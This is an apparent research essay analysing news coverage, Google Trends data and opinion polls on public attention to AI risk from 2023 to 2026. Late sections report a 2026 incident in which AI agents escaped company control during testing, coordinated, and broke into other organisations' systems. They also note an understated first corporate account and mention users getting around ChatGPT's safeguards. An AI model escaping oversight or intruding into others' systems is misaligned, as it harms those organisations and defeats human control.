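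Unusually, the study links news coverage to individual readers. Dubèl and colleagues surveyed a panel of Dutch adults several times in 2023 and asked how many days a week they read each outlet. For each person, they multiplied that figure by the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet had published in the four weeks before each survey, then summed the results across outlets. By January and February, 56 percent of the panel had heard of ChatGPT. Among those who had not, the model predicts that 45 percent of people with low exposure to the coverage (one standard deviation below average) would learn of it by the next survey, against 54 percent of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above).

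Exposure to news coverage had no measurable effect on opinions. People who read more emphatic coverage did not come to expect a larger effect on society, and those who read more negative coverage did not become more negative. Over the year, the panel's estimate of ChatGPT's influence fell slightly, and its view of that influence became slightly more favourable.

This evidence is limited because the researchers recorded reading habits only once, the panel shrank from 1,212 people to 750 between the second and fifth waves, and the articles were about a product, not necessarily its dangers. Still, the result suggests that the number of stories is a reasonable guide to what people have heard of but a poor guide to what they fear. A summit that doubled the number of stories about AI risk might make more people aware of the summit without changing how worried they are.

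### Which risks the stories cover

Opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers have focused on short-term AI risks more often than long-term ones. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched these newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318, read them all, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. In 31 of these, the main argument concerned a short-term risk, meaning a concrete, current problem such as racial bias in facial recognition. In 11, it concerned a long-term risk, meaning a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. The other 32 did not argue about risk.

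After the release of ChatGPT, pieces on short-term risk increased far more than pieces on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven long-term pieces. No computer scientist in the sample wrote one, and none of the 14 pieces by politicians was about long-term risk. With so few pieces, if one professor stopped writing, it could look like a decline in national concern. Bruinsma and colleagues plot cumulative totals, which never fall, so their chart cannot show whether interest in either kind of risk later faded.

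Similar topics dominate a much larger sample. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarise the effects, and assign each one to a category of the MIT repository. The model's labels agreed well with those of human readers on a test set of 300 effects. An article can report several effects, so the category shares for a country can add up to more than 100 percent.

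| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

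Failures of AI systems themselves appeared in about a fifth of articles in Israel and the United States, the two countries with the highest shares. Even within this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about weak safeguards, such as how easily users get around ChatGPT's rules, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. A count of "AI safety" stories would therefore combine these different concerns.

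News stories that used the phrase "existential risk" about AI were quite rare before the summer of 2023. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement, for articles that combined the phrase with AI. The search returned a little over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, and about 200 in British newspapers. By comparison, the 18 websites in the study by Ryazanov and colleagues published about 2,500 AI articles every three months in the six months after the release of ChatGPT. Many writers discuss extinction without using the phrase, so the Nexis figure is a minimum.

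The choice of search terms can also inflate a count. Researchers who read the Swedish opinion pieces found that three-quarters mentioned AI only in passing. Databases too large to read need other filters. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, searched for the names of language models and got 38,199 articles. Many had nothing to do with AI, because the name of Google's PaLM is also the word for a tree and part of the hand. After they required the company's name alongside the model's and removed duplicates and articles in other languages, 24,827 remained. Some irrelevant articles still seem to have been included, since one of the sample headlines from USA Today is about the prefabricated houses that Sears sold in the early twentieth century.

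### Peaks around policy events

Scheduled events do show up in some of these series. Shen found that most of the articles behind the highest points of the misinformation series were about policy: the development and passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. A program assigned the label "misinformation" by matching topics to categories with similar meanings, and in practice the series seems to follow regulation. Not all of these events count as scheduled, because a parliament publishes the date of a vote but a White House may give the press only a day's notice of an agreement with companies.

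According to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), daily coverage of AI in Brazil came in surges, each driven by one clear event. For example, a decision by the country's Superior Electoral Court on rules for the use of AI in that year's elections drove the surge on 27 and 28 February 2024. Coverage in the ten most frequent outlets in the sample tended to rise and fall together, with pairwise correlations between 0.37 and 0.73. Most topics appeared only intermittently, even after the researchers smoothed the data over seven days. Among debates about society, only the use of AI to make fake images appeared with some consistency.

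The Brazilian court and the European Parliament both made binding rules. Canada's first ministers' conferences raised parliamentary debate mainly on the subject the leaders had to settle, and news coverage may follow a similar pattern. If so, a summit that ends in a voluntary declaration should draw less coverage than a vote on a binding law, even when the summit has more famous guests.

Xian and colleagues also found that spikes in coverage coincided with major AI developments and with policy debates. Their collection covers English-language outlets worldwide from January 2018 to 18 November 2023. More than 3,000 of the items, about an eighth of the total, are press releases that companies distributed through PR Newswire and Business Wire. These measure how much companies want attention more than how much journalists give them.

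All of this evidence overstates the effect of events, because the researchers first found the peaks and then looked for an event to explain each one. In a field with several announcements a week, they were nearly certain to find something. Scheduled events that drew no coverage left no peak, so they never entered the analysis. To learn what scheduled events usually do, researchers would have to take every summit and report from a calendar and count the stories around each date, whether or not there was a peak.

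### November 2023

The Bletchley summit and the OpenAI board crisis would make an excellent natural comparison because they took place in the same month, when the technology, the public and the newsrooms were nearly the same. But the periods that researchers chose for their data happen to suit this comparison poorly.

| Count | Period | Bletchley, 1–2 November | Board crisis, 17–22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
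| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 – May 2023 | No | No |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 2000 – 25 October 2023 | Ends a week before | No |
| Dubèl and colleagues | January – October 2023 | Ends the day before | No |
| Xian and colleagues | 2018 – 18 November 2023 | Yes | First two days only |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 – October 2024 | Yes | Yes, with results for the whole period only |
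| Shen | 2016 – 2025 | Yes | Yes, sorted by type of risk |

None of these studies compares the two events on the same measure. Shen's daily data would allow this for one American newspaper, but in their current form they are more informative about kinds of risk than about particular weeks.

Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024* (2024) shows weekly worldwide searches for "OpenAI" on the Google Trends index. Interest surged around April 2023 and peaked at 100 in the week ending 19 November 2023, the week the board dismissed Sam Altman. That date was a Sunday, and Google Trends normally labels a week by the Sunday on which it begins, so the peak may belong to the following week, when Altman returned. Both weeks include part of the crisis.

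But the search term "OpenAI" suits only the crisis. Someone curious about Bletchley would have typed "AI summit" or "Bletchley Park", and the series does not include those searches, so the choice of term guarantees that the crisis comes out ahead.

The index doesn't show why people searched for OpenAI that week, but a few facts suggest that only a minority were thinking about danger. The board gave Altman's lack of candour as its reason for firing him and did not mention safety. The report of a staff letter about a threatening discovery came out only after Altman's return, so the peak in searches preceded it if Statista's label is right. Many people who type "OpenAI" simply want to reach the company's website, and searches also surged in April 2023 without any crisis. Others who searched during the week of the firing presumably wanted to know who was running the company.

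A fair comparison would not be hard. For searches, it would enter "AI safety summit", "Sam Altman" and "AI risk" in a single Google Trends query, so that all three share one scale, and use daily figures for November 2023. For news, it would use one database to count the articles that mention AI in the week from each event's first day. Someone would then read a random sample of perhaps 200 articles from each week and mark those in which harm from AI is a main subject. The crisis almost certainly produced more articles in total, but the summit could easily have produced more about risk. If one in twenty articles about the crisis dealt with danger, against half of those about the summit, the crisis would need ten times as much coverage to match the summit on risk.

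The later summits raise the same problem. Allaham and colleagues' study period includes the Seoul summit of May 2024. Shen's includes Seoul, the Paris summit of February 2025 and the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Neither study isolates these events. A series of reviews by CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients, is a slightly better source for the most recent events.

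### The press in 2026

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports CARMA's analysis of 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. The New Delhi summit and the second International AI Safety Report both came in February, but the executive summary mentions neither. It lists the main influences on coverage as Anthropic's clashes with the American government over export controls and military AI, the conflict between the United States and Iran, warnings by Pope Leo XIV, and the rivalry between the United States and China. The summary was written for public relations staff, so the omission is only weak evidence, but it suggests that neither event set the agenda.

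Coverage still became more critical. The share of positive articles fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share of negative ones rose from 13 to 28 percent, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026). Loss of human oversight dominated stories about risk in 2025, but in early 2026, Sanchis found, reporters turned to more immediate threats such as cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Attention to loss of control was declining in the half-year that contained both scheduled events.

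Attention to AI risk rose again after a sudden event in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. CARMA then reviewed 3,481 articles from July to September. Its website summary describes growing concern over safety, accountability and human control, but the full report requires registration. Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, reports that articles framing AI as a risk or harm made up 41 percent of coverage, up from 28 percent in 2025. In September, fear and concern accounted for 38 percent of the emotions CARMA recorded and excitement for 32 percent, the first time that fear had led. Coverage of the incident began as a cybersecurity story and grew into one about systems beyond human control.

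This is the best available sign that a shock can change the subject of AI coverage, since the theme that returned was the one the incident illustrated. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Between the first half of the year and the third quarter, positive coverage fell from 47 to 32 percent, while balanced coverage rose from 12 to 32 percent. Negative and neutral coverage together fell from 41 to 36 percent. Negative coverage had been 28 percent, so it cannot have gained more than eight points. Most of the change was a shift from positive to balanced articles. September also brought a round of public warnings about AI, and the quarterly figures do not separate their effect from that of the July incident.

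CARMA's numbers also don't measure the volume of news. CARMA says its 2025 edition drew on 12,000 articles from 37 markets, or 1,000 a month, and the 6,006 articles from early 2026 come to 1,001 a month. This similarity suggests that the analysts decide roughly how many articles to read, in which case the sample would be the same size even in a month with ten times as much news. The set of countries also changed from edition to edition. Sanchis found that European outlets describe AI risks as more severe than outlets elsewhere do, so a change in the mix of markets could shift the totals by itself.

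### The limits of Google Trends

Even careful researchers can read too much into the Google Trends index. Ryazanov and colleagues write that interest after the launch of ChatGPT reached levels "several orders of magnitude higher" than in the preceding year. But the index runs from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, so two values above zero can differ by at most a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. The comparison is also meaningless for "ChatGPT", one of the two terms they plotted, because the name did not exist before the launch.

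The scale can also hide real changes. If a researcher plots "AI risk" and "ChatGPT" on the same chart, "ChatGPT" is so much more common that the line for "AI risk" would probably lie flat along the bottom. A real doubling of interest in AI risk, from 0.3 to 0.6 on that scale, would disappear in the rounding. If "AI risk" were plotted alone, the same doubling would look large. Both charts are accurate, so an advocate and a sceptic could each pick the one they prefer.

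Worldwide interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on Google Trends on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks, and on 2 August dropped back to the steady growth of the months before. If summits drove attention, it should have been low in this period, because the Paris summit was four months in the past and the New Delhi summit was more than six months away.

One proposed explanation is that officials, lawyers and companies were looking for information about a European Commission consultation on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which opened on 6 June. The dates fit poorly, because searches rose a day before the consultation opened, and a six-week consultation would have closed in mid-July, two weeks before the drop. The drop does match the date when the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect, 2 August 2025, but searches ought to increase when a law comes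 into force, and it is strange for them to stop overnight. With two European dates in a single summer, a match could also easily be a coincidence.

The shape of the curve is the best clue to its cause. Human attention usually climbs fast and then fades over days or weeks. This curve steps up, stays flat and then steps down, which looks more like automated activity being switched on and off, such as a program sending searches, or a change in how Google processed the data. Nobody has established the cause. A regional breakdown could at least test the European explanation, since interest in a Brussels consultation should be concentrated in EU countries.

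The plateau could seriously distort a study of events. A researcher who used June and July 2025 as a quiet baseline would set it too high, and might conclude that the New Delhi summit or the incidents of 2026 had raised interest only a little. One who started the series in May 2025 would see a sudden rise and might attribute it to an event that week. But the plateau lasted longer than most estimates of a summit's effect, and no event explains it well. Search data alone are therefore weak evidence of attention to AI risk, and need to be checked against a second measure, such as a count of articles over the same dates.

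## Surveys and experiments on public concern

News coverage of ChatGPT made Dutch readers more aware of it without changing what they thought of it. To find out whether AI risk follows the same pattern, pollsters would have to repeat one question for years, but most surveys of opinion on AI cover only one point in time, as the statistics publication Our World in Data notes. The main exception on extinction is the polling firm YouGov, which has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

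### YouGov's question about extinction

The table gives the share of respondents who were very or somewhat concerned, and the events that fell between one reading and the next.

| Interviews | US sample | Concerned | Events since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | (ChatGPT's release and the pause letter came earlier) |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | None |
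| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | Extinction statement, Bletchley summit, start of the board crisis |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | End of the board crisis, Seoul summit |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | First full International AI Safety Report, Paris summit |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | No summit or annual report |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | Second International AI Safety Report, New Delhi summit |

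The wording of the concern question has hardly changed, but the questions around it have. When YouGov (2023) first asked it, on 3 April, it came straight after a question about pausing AI development that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll within days. The second poll began with human extinction from any cause, listed AI beside eight other possible causes, and asked about the pause only after the concern question. It skipped the concern question for the 10 percent who thought AI could not possibly end humanity. The total concerned was again 46 percent, so the order of the questions seems to matter little.

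The meaning of "concerned" is less clear, because people who think extinction very unlikely can still be very concerned about it, given how terrible it would be. In the second poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52). Only 43 percent were concerned about the end of humanity in general, fewer than were concerned about its end through AI. YouGov attributes this inconsistency to people being more likely to report concern when a cause is named. This bias should be about the same each time, so changes in the AI figure are more informative than its level.

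YouGov (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the spring poll. A change between two polls of that size also has to exceed about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only two changes in the table are that large. Concern fell by 7 points between November 2023 and the end of 2024, if the 36 percent figure reported second-hand in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* is right. It then rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

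Scheduled events do not explain either change. The Seoul summit took place during the long decline, and the rise came in a spring without a summit. The two intervals that contain both a summit and a full scientific report show gains of 1 and 2 points, which could be noise.

The poll of 20 November 2023 is the most informative about individual events, because YouGov (2023) took it eighteen days after Bletchley closed and on the fourth day of the board crisis. Suppose that an event raises concern by 10 points and that the effect has a half-life of 30 days. Only about 0.2 points of such an effect from the extinction statement of 30 May would have remained by 20 November, so this poll can't show whether the statement alarmed people that summer. If Bletchley had that effect, 6.6 points would have remained, but concern was 3 points lower than in April. The simplest explanation is that the summit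 moved opinion very little, though its effect may have faded within days, or concern may have fallen a long way by October and the summit brought part of it back. The share of people "not at all concerned" had meanwhile risen from 17 to 23 percent, and the board crisis had caused no visible alarm in its first three days.

The rise in concern in spring 2025 also cannot safely be credited to a particular event. Between March and June, the share of Americans who were very concerned about AI deepfakes rose by 5 points, as did the shares very concerned about dependence on technology, declining human creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings. A warning about extinction should raise fear of extinction more than worry about people meeting less often. The rise looks more like a general souring on AI that had started earlier. The share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society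 rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March and 47 percent in June, and was still 46 percent in spring 2026.

YouGov's headline figures for September 2026, after the incident at Hugging Face and around the time of a new round of public warnings, are split by ideology. In *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If liberals are about 28 percent of adults and concern changed little among everyone else, the rise among liberals adds about 5 points to the 2023 figure for all adults. Overall concern would then be around 50 percent, the highest in the series, though a shift among moderates could change this estimate by several points.

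Because the comparison covers three years, it cannot show how much of that rise came after the July incident and the September warnings. It does show that liberals went from slightly less worried than conservatives to much more worried. Concern about AI risk may be becoming partisan in the United States, and if so, future shocks could change opinion on only one side.

### The jump in 2023

YouGov's series begins four months after ChatGPT's release, so it has no baseline from before the release. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has one, though for a much milder question. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the "more concerned" share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022,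 then 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026.

Pew Research Center's (2026) questionnaire shows that the 2022 survey wave ran from 12 to 18 December, starting twelve days after ChatGPT's release, and the next wave ran from 31 July to 6 August 2023. The release therefore had no visible effect on worry in its first two weeks, and the 14-point rise came in the following seven and a half months. That period included the surge in online coverage in January and February, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement. Pew's data can't separate the effects of these events, which may have reinforced one another.

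Since then the total has stayed within 2 points, through the board crisis, four summits and two full editions of the International AI Safety Report. This looks like a lasting rise in the baseline, which fits the last stage of Downs's cycle except that no decline came before it. But institutions need not have sustained it. People come across AI every week at work or on their phones, and that may be enough to keep them uneasy. Pew's question also covers annoyance and job worries as much as catastrophe.

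The total stayed flat while age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited was 29 percent in 2022, 42 percent in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose to 59 percent in 2023 and then fell to 47 percent. The same summits are unlikely to have caused such different changes across generations, and jobs are a more likely reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026.

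Other questions show a dip in between. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was about 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in the latest survey, Gallup (2026). YouGov's extinction question followed a similar path, from 46 percent to 36 and back to 45. Gallup and YouGov both found this dip despite using different questions and samples, but Pew, whose question is about mixed feelings, did not. The resignations and incidents of summer 2026 added to a recovery that had already begun.

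### Who thinks of AI without being asked

All these polls mention AI before asking about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, instead asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counts those who name AI. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

Otto, writing for the Observatory, reports 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. Each sample had about 300 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The increase from April 2023 to April 2024 could easily be due to chance, even though Bletchley and the board crisis fell in between. The other two increases are probably real, and the evidence is stronger for the last one.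 Prolific users spend a lot of time online, where they are likely to encounter AI and arguments about it, so the true share among all Americans could be lower.

Otto calls the method rough, says that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and does not consider 24 percent very meaningful in itself. But the surveys do show the direction of change. Awareness kept rising through 2024 while concern in YouGov's polls was falling, so people can learn that AI belongs on a list of threats without worrying much about it.

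### Worry without priority

Far more American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction than rank it among their most important issues. The best evidence on this gap is in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

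A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not rank it among their top two issues. About 2 percent expected extinction and did rank AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. The figures are rounded, so the difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as an important issue.

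This has at least three possible explanations. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade did not predict how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority. Another possibility is that many people who tick "likely" do not really believe it, much as many of those who report concern about alien invasions presumably do not expect one. A third is that voters rank issues by what they think a government can fix, and see no policy on offer to prevent extinction. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right. An incident would make AI a higher priority under the first, might do so under the second, and would do little under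 the third without a policy to go with it.

YouGov's spring poll points to the same gap. Only 18 percent of Americans were very concerned about extinction, but 63 percent were very concerned about deepfakes, 57 percent about less human oversight of decisions and 54 percent about privacy. A decline in human oversight is a mild version of the loss of control that worries AI researchers, so the public may care more about loss of control than about extinction, its most extreme outcome.

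### The polls of September and October 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly. Other warnings from inside the industry followed, and pollsters began surveying the public within days. The polls asked different questions, and differences in wording can change results more than any event can, so the seemingly dramatic results may partly reflect how the questions were worded.

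SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, eleven months before the warnings, in which 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63 percent feared this outcome. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Both articles probably describe the Politico poll covered in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

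| Reported in | Time of poll | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Common Dreams | September 2026 | AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival | 73% |

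Differences in wording explain most of the apparent swing in these polls, in which fear halves in the eight months to June and nearly triples by the end of September. It is easier to agree with "could potentially threaten" than with "likely", because the first needs only a possibility. Even the two "likely" questions gave 53 and 27 percent, though one sampled all adults and the other registered voters. The Center for AI Safety cited 61 percent in May 2023 for a question about a threat to humanity's future, almost the same as the 63 percent of September 2026. By that comparison, concern barely changed over three years of warnings.

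Quinnipiac is more useful because it asked one question both before and after the summer. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent thought the opposite. These figures had changed little since March, despite the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings. The March release (Quinnipiac University, 2026) had no equivalent of the survival question. It reported that 80 percent were concerned about AI in general, but that was a different question, so the 80 and 73 percent figures do not show a fall in concern.

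YouGov's own summaries describe a rise in concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov titled its article on the week's warnings *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Together with the shift among liberals, this makes it fairly likely that worry about the largest risks rose in September, at least for a while. People's judgement of how AI affects their daily lives apparently did not change.

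Public support for slowing or regulating AI was strong, but it had been strong before. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options on the pace of development, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. In October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But three-quarters of Americans had already told YouGov in spring 2026 that they wanted more regulation of AI, and in April 2023 a majority had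 supported a six-month pause.

It is still unclear whether salience rose too. The headline results of the September and October polls cover worry, trust and policy, and none of them ranks AI against prices, health care or immigration. The last firm figure is the 6 percent in The Argument's poll, which predates the summer's shocks. If the magazine had repeated its question in October with the same wording and a new sample of 3,000 registered voters, it could have detected a rise from 6 to 8 percent.

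### Experiments with warnings

Polls taken before and after an event can't separate the effect of a warning from the effects of whatever else happened in those weeks. Experiments can isolate that effect by showing the warning to some people and not to others.

YouGov ran a small experiment in its second poll of April 2023, randomly assigning 1,000 respondents to one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause. Without any arguments, 57 percent supported a pause. When the question cited the pause letter and its signatories' fears, 61 percent did. When YouGov added the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks, support was 60 percent. With about 330 people per group, the 4-point gain from the warning has a margin of error of more than 7 points, so the true effect could be zero. In the first poll, taken shortly after the letter came out, support was 69 percent with the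 same wording that got 61 percent a few days later. Attention may have faded within a week, but the first poll also asked different questions beforehand.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used much larger experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation, the worry behind Emily Bender's criticism of the extinction statement. In three preregistered online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or promoted its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in all groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

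The experiments therefore count against the view that the two kinds of risk compete for a fixed supply of worry, at least within one person on one day. Newspapers have a fixed amount of space, so the competition between problems that Hilgartner and Bosk describe could still happen there. It is also unclear how long a headline's effect lasts after the survey. Participants in an experiment have to look at the headline, but other readers can scroll past it or never see it. This may partly explain why Dubèl and colleagues found no effect of news exposure on opinion outside the laboratory.

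*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is more pessimistic about such warnings, arguing that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. In its message tests on about a thousand people, risks to jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. It therefore recommends building political pressure over everyday harms first.

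The polls of early 2026 fit this almost perfectly. Three years after the extinction statement, 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and expecting extinction made little difference to whether they did. Even in late September, 52 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. The rise among liberals is harder to reconcile with this, because it is a 19-point change on the existential question itself. Warnings, or the events that made them credible, can evidently change how worried a large group of people say they are.

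Mobilisation, though, means taking action, such as joining a campaign, writing to a legislator or changing one's vote. Worry has been common for years without leading to much action, and use of the technology has grown alongside it. In the October 2025 poll that SmarterArticles describes, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A fair test of the paper's claim would also have to separate the effect of the September warnings from that of the July incident, in which AI agents broke into a company's systems. If that incident made the warnings persuasive, then their effect depended on a concrete harm, and the paper's main argument would survive the events of 2026.

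## The year 2026 as a side-by-side comparison

The summer of 2026 is a better test of how scheduled and sudden events draw attention than 2023, when the two kinds of event were about different things. In July 2026 a United Nations panel of scientists warned, as part of a published programme of meetings, that AI might cause catastrophic harm. In September a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic and gave a very similar warning. Between these warnings, AI companies admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

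### A week on the UN's calendar

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws its members from all five of the organisation's regions and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the report's web page, the central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in what AI can do. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The findings cover seven domains, including security, the economy, culture and child safety.

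Bengio was blunter in the press release. He said that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI was growing, and that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not do catastrophic harm, by themselves or in the hands of malicious users. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, included these remarks in the seventh of its nine paragraphs, under a headline that did not mention danger.

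The UN's own news service did better, putting the danger in the headline of its preview of the Geneva meeting, which also appeared in Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). But the photograph at the top showed a doctor in Mozambique explaining how nuclear technology helps to treat cancer. The article quoted only four organisers, the two chairs of the panel and the two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue. Bengio repeated his warning. Ressa talked about lies on social media, and the ambassadors talked about the benefits of AI and the gap between rich and poor countries. A reader could easily have thought that the meeting was mainly about development.

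The AI for Good summit, a UN event that began in 2017, took place in Geneva the same week. Euronews filed its video, *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026), under "Robot". The video lasts about a minute and a half and reports a new visitor record. One exhibit was a humanoid robot that displayed President Trump's face. Two months later The Nation, an American magazine, illustrated an article about out-of-control AI agents with a photograph of the robot.

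The organisers were also unlucky in the news they had to compete with. The attack on Iran, the war in Ukraine, a heatwave and the football World Cup were among the subjects trending on the Euronews site around that time. Hilgartner and Bosk's theory predicts this kind of competition for space.

### Eight weeks of disclosures

News of the Hugging Face break-in came nine days after the Dialogue closed. OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control during a test, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation (Futrelle, 2026), reports that Anthropic's agents had got into four other companies and Meta's into one.

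OpenAI's first account understated the incident. On 18 August, *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that the agents had cooperated before the attack and that members of Congress were demanding urgent action. Later that month, outside researchers whom OpenAI had brought in published a 91-page report finding that about 1,200 agents had acted together. Ajeya Cotra, one of those researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

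This fits Molotch and Lester's category of scandal. OpenAI controlled its first announcement but not the ones that followed. Reuters reported a break-in at a German wiki before the company acknowledged it. On 11 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a widely used library of software code, though it called their actions "benign". News came out about every two weeks, so attention had no time to return to its baseline. Any warning in September would therefore reach a public that had been hearing about runaway agents since July, an advantage the UN panel did not have.

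### The resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

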